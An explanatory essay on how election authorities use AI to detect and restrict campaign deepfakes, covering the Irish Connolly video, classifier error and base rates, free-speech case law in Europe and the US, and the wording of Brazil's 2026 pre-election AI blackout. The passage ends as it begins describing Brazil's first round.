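# AI and the policing of political speech by state authorities: legitimacy and error

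## How governments and election commissions use AI on campaign speech

During election campaigns, some governments, election commissions and electoral courts use AI to search social media for posts they consider false, faked or unlawful. Others write rules or send orders that social media companies carry out with their own software. The main target is deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered audio, images or video that make a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Generative AI has made deepfakes fast and cheap to produce. In a UK Electoral Commission survey about the 2024 general election, around a quarter of voters said they had seen or heard one, though such a survey misses anyone who did not realise that what they saw or heard was fake.

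### The Connolly deepfake

On the evening of 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, an account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a video made to look like a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. An AI copy of a real newsreader announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and an AI copy of Connolly confirmed it "with great regret". A copy of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically. The video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025).

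Barry Scannell, a lawyer on the Irish government's AI advisory council, said in RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake* that the video had sent him to news sites to check whether the story was true. Whoever made it had mixed real and synthetic footage and copied RTÉ's set and graphics correctly.

The video had carried an AI label on YouTube but not on Facebook, according to *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and a partner group. Meta, which owns Facebook, then removed the account under its own rules against impersonation. YouTube also closed the account on its site. X left the video up and said it would label it as manipulated media.

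Ireland's election commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin, had meanwhile flagged the video to platforms through channels agreed in advance and asked for an urgent review. According to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*, the commission's head, Art O'Leary, later told a parliamentary committee that his staff caught the video within minutes. If so, the commission knew about the video for most of the 12 hours it was on Facebook. RTÉ did not report whether software or a person spotted it first. It is also unclear whose message led Meta to remove the video, since The Irish Times linked the removal to another newspaper's inquiry.

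There is no sign that the video changed the result. Connolly had led by 38 per cent to 20 in a poll the week before, and she won with 63 per cent of first-preference votes, according to International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*. If the same video had appeared on the last night of a close race, there would be more reason to worry that it had affected the outcome.

### From post to appeal

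If a commission had been running detection software on the night the Connolly video appeared, the software would first have had to collect the post. Monitors usually follow chosen accounts, keywords and hashtags, and they mostly see only public material. Aidan O'Brien and Eileen Culloty, of the Irish hub of the European Digital Media Observatory (a research network co-funded by the EU), describe their own monitoring of the election this way in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (2026). They identify closed Facebook groups and small communities unknown to the monitors as the main blind spots. The choice of accounts and keywords can also bias the results politically, because if a watch list contains only opposition accounts, the software will flag only opposition posts, however good it is.

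Next, software called a classifier scores how likely a post is to belong to a category, such as "deepfake". Developers usually train a classifier on many examples of real and fake material, and the score measures how closely the post resembles those examples. It does not establish whether a clip would deceive anyone or whether it breaks the law, and an openly labelled parody of Connolly might score as high as the forgery. A second clue may come from provenance metadata, which is data attached to a file that records how someone made or edited it, for example under an industry standard called C2PA. Missing metadata proves little, because people can remove it and many genuine files never had any.

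The operator then needs a threshold, the score above which the system flags a post or acts on it. Any threshold will produce both false positives, which are lawful posts that the system wrongly flags or removes, and false negatives, which are unlawful or deceptive posts that it misses. With the same classifier, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

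The proportion of flagged posts that are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all scanned posts that are what the software is looking for. If 100 of a million posts are deepfakes, software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of lawful posts will flag about 10,000 lawful posts, or roughly 110 for each deepfake it finds. Deepfakes are rare among campaign posts, so even a system with a fairly low error rate can produce flags that are mostly mistakes.

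This is why many designs add human review after the automated score. In the UK pilot, according to the Electoral Commission, a human analyst reviews every potential deepfake before anyone acts on it. The analyst can consider whether the content is satire, whether a voter would take it as real, and whether any rule forbids it, none of which the score measures.

If the analyst agrees with the flag, the authority picks a response. It can:

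- notify the candidate, who can then deny the story
- publish a correction itself
- ask for a label on the post
- send a removal request, which the platform may refuse
- send a removal order, which binds the platform in law
- refer the matter to the police

Authorities use some enforcement measures far more than others. *Deepfakes, real votes* reports that, at one count before South Korea's local elections of June 2026, the national election commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 deepfake-related posts. It had issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation.

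Whether a request has legal force behind it matters in practice. During the Irish campaign, O'Brien and Culloty and their colleagues flagged 177 items to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn, none of which had any duty to respond. The platforms acted on 87. These included 49 items that were illegal under Irish law, mostly photographs of ballots posted before the polls closed, and the platforms acted on every illegal item flagged. They acted on 38 of the remaining 128, or about 30 per cent. Only 13 of 85 items flagged as election disinformation led to any action. A photograph of a ballot is easier to judge than a claim about a rigged nomination, so legal force cannot explain the whole gap. Still, platforms seem much more likely to act when a researcher or an official can point to a clear breach of law than when they can point only to a platform's terms of service.

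The last stage is appeal, which varies with the response. Someone who receives a removal order, or learns of one, can in principle challenge the authority that issued it. After a removal request, the platform decides under its own rules, as Meta did with the Connolly video. The person who posted may then be able to complain only to the platform, and may never find out that an official made the request.

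### Who runs the software

Authorities use three broad arrangements. In the first, the authority runs the classifier itself. The UK's Electoral Commission did this with a Home Office innovation unit in a pilot before the May 2026 elections, but gave no threshold or error rate in its launch statement. In the second, the authority finds content and orders platforms to remove it. Platforms in India have three hours to obey a court order or an authorised government notice, and there is no published method for the public to check how officials select the posts. In the third, the authority makes a rule and platforms enforce it with automated tools. Brazil's electoral court has imposed an AI blackout, a period around polling day when campaigns may not publish new AI-made or AI-altered content, even with a label. Platforms do much of the work of finding violations, using classifiers that outsiders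 cannot inspect.

The arrangement determines who holds the evidence of error. An authority that runs its own classifier has the scores and the analysts' verdicts and could publish both. Under a general rule, the state may never see the individual posts, and the company holds the record of mistakes. If the rule penalizes the company for leaving unlawful posts up but not for removing lawful ones, the company has good reason to set a low threshold for removal.

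Real systems mix these forms. South Korea's interior ministry and National Forensic Service developed a detector for manipulated video and audio with a reported accuracy of 92 per cent, according to Ahn (2026), in *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election*. That figure does not separate false positives from false negatives. The large web portal Naver runs its own filter for malicious comments and works with the election commission on deletion requests about candidates, as Digital Today reports.

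Detection does not guarantee removal there either. The Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* cites the commission's own totals, which show that it found 251,379 posts that violated election law across four elections between 2022 and 2025, and that 11,105 remained online despite its requests. These totals cover all kinds of unlawful election posts, so they are a poor guide to deepfakes.

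Election bodies now also use the technology they help to regulate. The UK commission has designed an AI assistant for writing newsletters, with staff correcting its output, as Arizona State University describes. It also issues guidance to parties and searches for their opponents' deepfakes. Using AI conflicts slightly with helping to regulate it, because a commission that relies on a detector has a reason to defend the detector's reputation, and every monitoring tool it acquires gives it a closer view of the people it oversees. Vijay Rangarajan, the UK commission's chief executive, has doubted that it is the right body to monitor social media on a large scale, and told a party conference panel that others could do it better, according to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*.

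### Accuracy and legitimacy

A government's use of AI to police campaign speech can be illegitimate even if the software never makes a mistake. Suppose a ministry led by a minister standing for re-election used such software to search only for deepfakes that hurt the governing party. Every flag would be correct, but the opposition would still have good reason to object, because forgeries aimed at its own candidates would stay up.

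Political scientists and lawyers would say that such a system lacks procedural legitimacy, which is acceptance of a decision because of how it was made, regardless of who gains from it. The danger in the example is incumbent capture, in which people who hold office and want to keep it control the system, openly or covertly. They can do this by choosing the watch list, the threshold for each category, or the cases that get a fast response, without tampering with the classifier. South Korea's detector comes from an interior ministry, part of the executive. This is not evidence of misuse, but it raises more concern about capture than a detector run by an independent commission would.

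Independence, on the other hand, does not improve a commission's detection tools. Ireland's commission has a chairperson nominated by the Chief Justice, which gives it some distance from the parties, but an equally independent body could still buy a detector that fails on compressed video or regional accents. A report behind DSIT's *Deepfake detection technology*, which the UK's science and technology department commissioned in late 2024, found that detection was still in its early stages. The technology has advanced since then, but *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that UK ministers rejected a ban on political deepfakes in December 2026, saying there was no failsafe way to tell when something was made by AI. Even an impartial commission can do damage if it wrongly declares a genuine recording fake, because it then puts false information into the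 campaign with official authority. *Fighting the Fakes* (Eichler, 2026) also raises this risk.

### The case for acting and the case against

The main argument for acting is that a false announcement of a candidate's withdrawal can reach tens of thousands of people in one night, before any court can hear both sides. A voter who stays at home because they believe the election is cancelled cannot vote later. Even with more time, the law may offer little help. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025), an intellectual property lawyer said that bringing meaningful action over such a deepfake was "a challenge" under Irish law. The commission that runs the election also knows for certain whether it is going ahead, so it can correct a false claim of cancellation without taking a view on who should win.

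When governments don't act, companies still decide which political speech to remove. TikTok removed one of five posts claiming that the Irish government had banned candidates from running, left the other four up, and could not tell O'Brien and Culloty why. A public body with published rules might have to give reasons for such decisions.

This argument is strongest for warnings and corrections. O'Leary compared the work to "whack-a-mole", which seems fair, since the Connolly video was still on X after Facebook had removed it. But the candidate and the commission can issue a prompt denial without finding every copy.

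Opponents argue that the state should not judge what voters may hear while they are deciding who runs it, especially since officials' careers, budgets and sometimes seats depend on the result. They also object that mistakes can't be repaired after the vote. If a lawful post is taken down three days before the election and restored a week later, it can no longer influence voters' choice, even if the removal is found to have been an error.

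Powers of this kind also tend to spread. *Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman, 2025) surveyed 193 countries and found that the number with laws against false information online rose from 37 in 2016 to 102 in 2023. Countries with weaker civil liberties adopted these laws first, but the steepest growth is now in Western states. What counts as fake news can also expand. Singapore's Media Literacy Council once listed satire as an example and had to issue a correction. In South Korea, the campaign against election deepfakes ran alongside a wider one against "black propaganda such as false and fake news". Police had caught 921 people on suspicion of the latter by 27 May 2026, according to Digital Today.

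Supporters can answer that a narrow remit limits the danger. Ball reports that Rangarajan described such a remit to the conference panel, saying that his commission does not arbitrate between candidates' rival claims and concentrates on statements that could undermine the running of the election. The Connolly video easily fits that description. But the commission's pilot also looked for clips that falsely depict candidates, and the Electoral Commission gave as an example fake audio of a candidate making offensive remarks. Officials can quickly check whether Friday's vote is going ahead. It is much harder to establish what a candidate said in private, and the candidate has a strong incentive to call a genuine recording fake.

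## When the law lets a state restrict political speech

Before an election commission buys a classifier or sets a threshold, it has to know which posts the law allows it to act against. The law also determines what counts as an error, so a commission that does not know which posts are lawful cannot count its false positives.

### The three-part test

The most widely accepted rule comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. More than 170 states have joined it, including the UK, South Korea, Brazil, India and the United States. Article 19 protects freedom of expression. Under Article 19(3), a state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction is provided by law, serves one of a short list of aims, and is necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. The main guide to these conditions is *General comment No. 34* (2011) by the UN Human Rights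 Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty.

A law that restricts speech must be public and precise enough for people to know in advance what they may not publish, and it may not give officials unlimited discretion. A ban on "harmful election content" would fail, because a satirist and the analyst reviewing the satirist's post would both have to guess what the ban covers.

A state may restrict political speech only to protect the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals, not to spare a government from criticism. The Committee counts the right to vote among the rights of others.

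Necessity is usually the hardest condition to meet. The state has to identify a specific threat, show a "direct and immediate connection" between the post and the threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work. The Committee places a particularly high value on open debate about political figures, so insulting a minister does not by itself justify a penalty. It also advises states to consider not punishing false statements about public figures published by mistake and without malice. The Committee has accepted that a state may restrict opinion polls just before a vote, but it has criticised governments for blocking political commentary during election periods.

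These duties bind public authorities at every level. A commission therefore can't assume that a removal request is exempt from the test just because the platform is free to refuse it, particularly if the commission could also fine the platform.

A prior restraint is when officials stop speech before it reaches the public, instead of penalising it afterwards. The Committee's general comment does not use the term. Its closest language is a call for a press that can comment on public issues "without censorship or restraint". American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Automated filters make the issue more pressing because they can block a post at upload, before anyone has seen it and without any official reviewing it. Brazil's AI blackout raises a similar concern because it bans a whole class of content in advance. Taking down a post that is already public is less drastic,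 but just before polling day it can have much the same effect.

### Two invented posts

Suppose two posts appear on the day before an election. One is a notice with the election commission's logo, announcing that a computer failure has cancelled voting in the northern districts. The other is an AI-made video of the health minister as a bloated puppet, stuffing hospital money into her pockets while a copy of her voice sings about it.

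The fake notice is the easier case for the state. Legislators can precisely define an offence of knowingly publishing false information about when, where or how to vote. If they have not, and no other law covers the notice, the commission cannot order its removal, though it can still say publicly that the notice is false. Restricting the notice clearly serves a legitimate aim, because the notice threatens other people's right to vote. It also leads directly to harm, since anyone who believes it will stay at home the next day.

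A public correction is less intrusive than removal, and the commission should issue one immediately. But a correction will not reach everyone who saw the notice, so removing it as well seems proportionate. The order should cover the notice and its copies, not the whole account. It should also exempt journalists who repost the image to warn people, although their posts are difficult to distinguish with software that recognises only the image. Someone who shared the notice believing it was real should have the post removed but not be fined.

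The caricature should stay up. Most criticism of a candidate is meant to harm their prospects, so a law against AI content "likely to harm a candidate's prospects" gives people little idea of what it forbids, even if it appears to cover the caricature. Protecting the minister's reputation is a legitimate aim, but removal is unnecessary because nobody will think she is a puppet, and she can answer the same day. If the song makes a specific false accusation, she can sue for defamation later.

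Now suppose someone circulates only the audio, presenting it as a leaked recording of the minister boasting about taking the money. Listeners may then believe that she said it. A rule against passing off synthetic speech as genuine could be precise enough, and the harm to her is more serious. But the authority would have to establish overnight that the recording is fake, with the minister herself as its main witness.

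### Poland's 24-hour trials

Courts had to decide campaign disputes quickly long before AI. Since 1998, Polish law has allowed candidates to ask a court to ban campaign material that contains untrue information. The court has 24 hours to rule, the loser has 24 hours to appeal, and the appeal court has another 24 to decide (Krzywoń, 2021, *Summary Judicial Proceedings as a Measure for Electoral Disinformation*).

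In 2006, Zenon Brzeziński, a candidate in local elections in southern Poland, gave churchgoers a booklet that criticised the mayor's handling of contracts with a water company and said a councillor had received municipal subsidies for a company she managed. The mayor and the councillor took him to court. According to Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, the court telephoned Brzeziński on the morning of 27 October to summon him to a hearing at 1.30 that afternoon, which he could not attend. A few hours later, the court found the booklet untrue and malicious, banned him from distributing it, and ordered him to publish an apology in two newspapers and pay a sum to charity.

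In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that Poland had violated Brzeziński's freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which sets a test similar to the Covenant's. The Polish courts had immediately classed his statements as lies without examining whether they had a factual basis, and had expected him to prove them true. The European Court also thought that the combined penalties would discourage others from taking part in local debate.

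The European Court of Human Rights did not object to the 24-hour limit, and said that the need to correct "fake news" quickly justified a summary procedure. It also rejected Brzeziński's complaint about having only three hours' notice, because he had not mentioned any obstacle to attending when the Polish court telephoned. Ó Fathaigh criticises the judges for avoiding the main problem, and he seems right, because three hours is very little time to find a lawyer and collect evidence about municipal water contracts. Brzeziński received a remedy from the European Court 12 years after he applied for it.

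The Polish procedure could also be too slow to help voters. The European Court had found violations in two earlier cases, and Krzywoń notes that in both the Polish courts ruled only after the election. In *Kita v. Poland* (2008), the first ruling came almost three weeks after the vote and the appeal ruling eight months after it.

Two years after *Brzeziński*, the European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result in *Case of Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), finding no violation. Jan Staniszewski, the editor of a free local newsletter, had attacked his mayor before the 2014 elections. He learned of the claim against him at 10.45 one morning, and the hearing was at 9 the next, which he said left him no time to appoint a lawyer. The mayor brought evidence that the municipality owed about 7.8 million zlotys, not 10 million, and that he owned 19 hectares of land, not 40. On appeal, Staniszewski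 did not dispute that his statements were untrue.

The difference is better explained by the evidence the Polish judges had in the later case, which concerned figures that anyone could check. Lighter penalties cannot explain it, because Staniszewski and his publisher had to pay 10,000 zlotys to charity, twice what Brzeziński paid, and the Polish court also seized two editions of the newsletter. It is still uncomfortable that in both cases a sitting mayor used the fast procedure against a critic. The European Court also allows governments some leeway, known as a margin of appreciation, in judging what is necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee rejects this approach, so it might be less likely to uphold the same procedure.

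Krzywoń argues that fast trials are acceptable if judges rule only on facts, leave opinions to voters, and mostly limit themselves to stopping or correcting the false claim. The complaint should also have to come from someone outside the state, such as a candidate or a party. He finds it hard to imagine a democracy in which public authorities assess the truth of campaign claims on their own initiative, partly because they could do so selectively. This is a serious objection to a commission that scans posts with its own classifier, since scanning starts the process without a complaint. A commission could partly meet the objection by using its software only to alert candidates, who would then decide whether to go to court.

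Under a 2018 French law, a judge has 48 hours to rule on a request to stop false information during the three months before an election. The judge can grant the request only if the information is manifestly false and likely to affect the vote, and if someone is spreading it deliberately, on a mass scale, and by artificial or automated means. A network of bots pushing the fake polling notice would probably meet these conditions, but one person posting the puppet video would not.

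### When a complaint does the damage

The leading American case concerned the harm a complaint can do before anyone rules on it. In 2010, the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Steve Driehaus, an Ohio congressman seeking re-election, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Ohio made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly publish a false statement about a candidate. Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission, and his lawyers threatened the billboard's owner, who refused to display the message. A panel of the commission then voted 2 to 1 that the group had probably broken the law. Driehaus lost the election and dropped the complaint, so the commission never decided whether the accusation was true.

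In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the advocacy group could challenge Ohio's law against false campaign statements without waiting to be prosecuted, because the threat of enforcement was credible. The Court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Anyone could file a complaint, including a political opponent, and the target might then have to spend the last days of a campaign answering it instead of campaigning. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2016. It objected that Ohio did not screen out frivolous complaints, that the law covered trivial falsehoods, and that nothing guaranteed a final ruling before the election.

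Fast proceedings caused problems in both countries. Brzeziński received a judgment that looked final before he could defend himself. In Ohio, a quick preliminary finding could discredit a speaker before the vote, with the full decision coming only afterward. A public announcement that software has flagged a post as a "suspected deepfake" could also discredit a speaker. Platforms, like the billboard's owner, have little reason to risk a lawsuit over someone else's message.

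### California's deepfake laws

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, publicly denounced it, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case summary by Kohls's own lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. On 17 September, Newsom signed two laws against election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

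Neither law called for the state to run a classifier. One of them, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove deceptive posts about candidates that users reported near an election. Judge John Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and did not base the decision on free speech, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. California had agreed not to enforce AB 2655 during the case, so there is no record of which detection tools platforms would have used under it or how often they would have removed lawful posts.

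The other law, AB 2839, let officials, candidates and anyone who received a deceptive deepfake sue over it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that this law violated the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution. Judge Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means available, and he found that this one did not.

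Part of the problem was that AB 2839 treated opposing messages differently, covering fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that made a candidate look better. It also covered speech that had not yet hurt anyone, and Mendez described its effects as "far-reaching prior restraints". He cited *Driehaus* on the danger of malicious lawsuits, which was greater under AB 2839 because almost anyone could sue.

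He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate promising open borders might please some voters and anger others, so nobody could say in advance whether it was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate. At the hearing, California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered Kohls's Harris video, which had started the case. If the state's own lawyer could not classify a well-known video after a year of litigation, platform reviewers would have had little chance of classifying thousands of obscure ones.

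AB 2839 let satirists publish if they added a disclaimer, but the disclaimer would often have filled the whole screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". He found no part of the law that he could keep after striking down the rest.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists briefs from January and March 2026, and its summary showed no decision as of August 2026. According to the institute, the March brief defends the ruling on AB 2655 on both Section 230 and free speech grounds, so the judges could uphold that ruling under Section 230 alone and leave the constitutional question open. Mendez's order on AB 2839 shields only the people and companies that sued from enforcement of the law, which is a narrower reach than the headlines suggested.

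Minnesota's law, which makes spreading certain election deepfakes a crime, has lasted longer so far. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a state legislator. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the refusal that August. The courts held that Kohls's labelled parodies did not put him at risk under the law and that Franson had waited too long to sue, so they did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

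### The case for narrow laws

Supporters of regulation can accept much of the California ruling and still defend a narrower law. Mendez suggested that California could limit its ban to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. The Supreme Court had indicated in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Officials can check whether such a message is true without taking sides, as they could with the false cancellation in the Connolly video.

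They also argue that counter-speech, which means replying to or correcting posts instead of removing them, may come too late. California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, and the chatbot Grok can work on a large scale. But he gave no figure for how quickly such corrections appear, and on the night before a vote, speed matters more than how many posts are eventually corrected. His reasoning is therefore more convincing for a satirical video posted in July than for a false notice about polls closing posted on polling day.

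Even a narrow law against false claims about voting needs careful wording. A voter who posts that a polling station has run out of ballots may know more than the election commission does, but software trained to find false claims could easily flag the warning. A safer law would cover false statements of the official rules, such as the election date or opening hours, and exclude reports of how voting is going.

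A law about voting procedures would also miss some serious deception. In January 2024, automated calls using a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire to stay at home during the primary, as Chesterman recounts. Urging people not to vote is normally lawful, and the UN Human Rights Committee specifically protects calls for a boycott where voting is voluntary. The calls were deceptive because they used Biden's voice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025), defending AB 2839 in court, compared it to laws against impersonating officials but conceded that it went further. A law that covered only realistic impersonation, and didn't require anyone to predict electoral harm, would avoid some of the faults that Mendez found, though American courts might still reject it.

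*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) argues that current American case law protects most AI-made political falsehoods and probably also prevents states from telling platforms what to remove. Mei considers this a failure because courts are using a right meant to support self-government to block laws that protect elections. Legislators still have to work within that case law.

### Which restrictions are likely to survive

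The table shows the likely result for common kinds of campaign content, assuming a clear law and a fair procedure. Without these, even the result in the first row might not hold.

| Content | Under the Covenant and the European Convention | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| False date, place or cancellation of voting | The state can probably restrict it | The state can probably restrict it if the law is narrow |
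| Threats meant to keep people from voting | The state can restrict them | The state can restrict them |
| False and checkable claim about a candidate | A court may restrict it after weighing evidence | Mostly protected, unless it amounts to defamation or fraud |
| Realistic fake of a candidate, presented as genuine | Possible, if the authority can prove that it is fake | Unsettled: California's broad law failed, and Minnesota's has survived early challenges |
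| Obvious satire, including AI-made satire | Protected | Protected |
| Harsh opinion about a minister | Protected | Protected |

None of these cases depends on whether someone used AI. A fake polling notice typed by hand is as harmful as one made by a model, and the puppet video is lawful even though it is entirely synthetic. A classifier that detects only AI-made material would therefore miss the typed notice and flag the puppet video.

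## Writing a rule that software can apply

Laws on campaign speech usually forbid a post because of what it means or what it might do to voters. *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), a set of campaign rules from Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), refers to facts that are "notoriously untrue or gravely out of context". California's failed law covered fakes "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate. Software cannot directly measure a post's meaning or its likely effect on voters. It can find a face swap, a metadata tag or a match with a known file, and whoever writes the rule has to decide how far to trust these as signs of deception.

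### What software can detect

Matching is the most dependable method. Once a court has ruled that a video is unlawful, a platform can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and compare every new upload with it. Good fingerprints still match after someone crops or compresses the video. Brazil's resolution makes use of matching by requiring platforms that know of a removal order to also take down identical or "substantially equivalent" content without waiting for a new order. Matching can't identify a forgery that nobody has examined yet.

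A metadata tag gives a different kind of clue. Under the C2PA standard, a file can record that a camera took a picture and that an editing program later changed it with AI. The standard has separate entries for images generated entirely by a model and photographs with some generated parts, so a platform could treat the two differently. But the tag only describes how someone made the file, so a forged resignation speech can carry the same tag as a harmless birthday card for the mayor.

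When there is no match or tag, a classifier can look for traces of manipulation, such as a seam around a face or lips out of sync with the sound. But compression and ordinary retouching can leave similar traces, and the best forgeries leave few.

Large language models can do more than older classifiers. They can read a caption, recognise a singing puppet as satire, and compare a stated closing time with the official one. But some of the necessary facts are not in the post. Nobody can tell from a recording alone whether a minister really made a remark at a private dinner. A genuine video of a 2018 riot, reposted as if it happened yesterday, is clearly and gravely out of context, but it contains no face swap or AI tag, so software would catch it only if it had the original to compare.

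### Five rules, ranked by judgment

Two harmless posts are useful for testing a rule. One is the AI-made video of the health minister as a singing puppet. The other is a campaign photograph of a candidate outside a school. Her staff used a phone's AI eraser to remove a litter bin from the picture.

The table starts with the rule that requires the least judgment. It lists only mistakes that would occur even if the software worked perfectly, so they come from the wording of the rule.

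| Rule | What someone has to judge | Puppet video | Edited photograph | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI content showing a public figure | Whether anyone used AI | Removed | Removed | Typed lies, forgeries made without AI, real footage with a false caption |
| No unlabelled AI content | Also whether the label is clear enough | Removed unless labelled | Removed unless labelled or exempt | The same, plus labelled fakes that still mislead |
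| No false statements of the voting rules | Whether a statement matches the official rules | Stays up | Stays up | All deception about candidates |
| No realistic false depiction of a candidate | Whether the event happened and whether viewers would believe it | Stays up | Stays up | Written lies, real footage with a false caption |
| No "misinformation" | Truth, context and often intent | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |

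A ban on all AI content is easy to apply because nobody has to decide what is true or who might believe it. It also changes what counts as an error. Removing the puppet video is a false positive if AI satire is lawful but correct if all AI content is banned, so the ban reduces the number of false positives without any improvement in the software. An authority could therefore report very few errors while removing a great deal of harmless speech.

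A labelling rule at least lets satirists publish, though the label weakens the joke. Software can easily check whether someone has filled in a form. Brazil's resolution, for example, requires platforms that sell political promotion to provide a field where advertisers declare any use of AI. It is harder to check whether a caption in the corner of a video is legible on a phone. Only honest campaigns will label their posts, so the authority still needs a detector to find the deceptive ones, which matter most. And if a photograph with a litter bin edited out has to carry the same label as a cloned voice, voters may learn to ignore the label.

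To apply a rule about voting procedures, the software needs one fact from outside the post, the official timetable. The puppet and the photograph both stay up because neither makes a claim about how to vote. But an old joke tells the other side's supporters that their polling day is Monday, and a few voters may take it seriously. A reviewer would have to look at who posted it and how, since the same sentence on a fake commission notice is an attempt to stop people voting.

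A ban on false depictions comes closest to covering what most people fear from deepfakes, but it is harder to apply. Suppose the candidate's staff had used the same eraser to remove a convicted fraudster standing next to her. The metadata could be the same as when they removed the litter bin, but the edit would hide something voters might care about. To apply the ban, someone has to know who was in the original picture and why it matters.

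A "misinformation" rule needs the most judgment and gives officials the most discretion. A court can narrow the question, as the TSE did on 14 August 2026 in a case about AI content. The justices distinguished criticism, which expresses a value judgment or a rhetorical association, from factual accusations, which attribute specific, verifiable conduct to a candidate and need at least some basis in reality. The distinction is sensible but hard to automate. The puppet's song about stolen hospital money could be a jibe at spending cuts or an accusation of theft, depending on the words and on what the audience already knows.

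A rule that needs little judgment is therefore not necessarily good. The voting-procedure rule probably offers the best balance, because it needs only a little judgment and removes very little that is harmless. For the last days of its 2026 campaign, Brazil chose the rule at the top of the table.

### The wording of Brazil's blackout

The TSE writes the detailed rules for Brazilian campaigns and judges disputes under them. Its justices unanimously approved Resolution 23.755 on 2 March 2026, after a public hearing and 326 suggestions. The AI blackout is a single new paragraph in the resolution. It bans anyone from publishing, republishing or paying to promote new synthetic content, made or altered by AI or an equivalent technology, that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. The ban runs from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it ends and applies even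 to labelled content.

Outside those four days, campaigns may use AI content if they disclose it prominently and name the technology. A separate rule from 2024 bans deepfakes throughout the campaign.

When someone breaks the blackout, the platform must remove the post immediately, on its own initiative or on a judge's order. A platform that fails to do so can be jointly liable with the person who posted it. The resolution sets no matching penalty for removing a lawful post.

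The paragraph looks simple, but it leaves several questions open:

- **Altered content.** The text covers AI-altered content that "uses" a person's image. Nunes Marques, the justice who drafted it, told his colleagues that it covered content that "modifies" a person's image, voice or statements. The photograph without its litter bin uses the candidate's image but does not modify it, so the text seems to ban it and his explanation does not.
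- **Routine editing.** The 2024 labelling rule exempts adjustments to picture and sound quality, logos, and customary montages such as a candidate pasted beside a supporter. That exemption applies to the duty to label, and the blackout paragraph does not repeat it.
- **New content.** A platform knows when someone uploaded a file to its own service. It may not know that the same video had been circulating elsewhere for a month.
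- **Public figures.** The paragraph does not define them. A face-recognition system would need a list, and someone would have to decide whether footballers and dead presidents belong on it.
- **Ordinary voters.** Another article in the same rules allows limits on an identifiable voter's online speech only if it offends a candidate's or party's honour or image, or spreads facts known to be untrue. A voter who posts a flattering AI portrait of a candidate could reasonably rely on that article, but a detector would see only the portrait.

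The resolution also leaves out messages that individuals send privately or in restricted groups. This protects private conversation, but a cloned voice could spread through family chats on the last night while a platform removes a labelled cartoon from a public page.

The court had narrowed a related rule a month before the vote. According to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), it held that AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, and that the ban applies only to electoral propaganda. The puppet video would not count as a deepfake under that definition. But the blackout paragraph covers "synthetic content" without mentioning deepfakes, so the ruling did not clearly protect the video during the last 72 hours.

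Some election lawyers think the distinction between deepfakes and other AI content was already out of date. Coura, Liz and Gomes argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that generative models can now produce, with no original video, what once required manipulating real footage. Similar fakes can then fall under different rules because of how they were made. A definition based on what a viewer sees would avoid this problem, but it would be harder to check with metadata.

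### The first round

Brazil voted on Sunday 4 October 2026. Meta ran the software that enforced the blackout on Facebook and Instagram.

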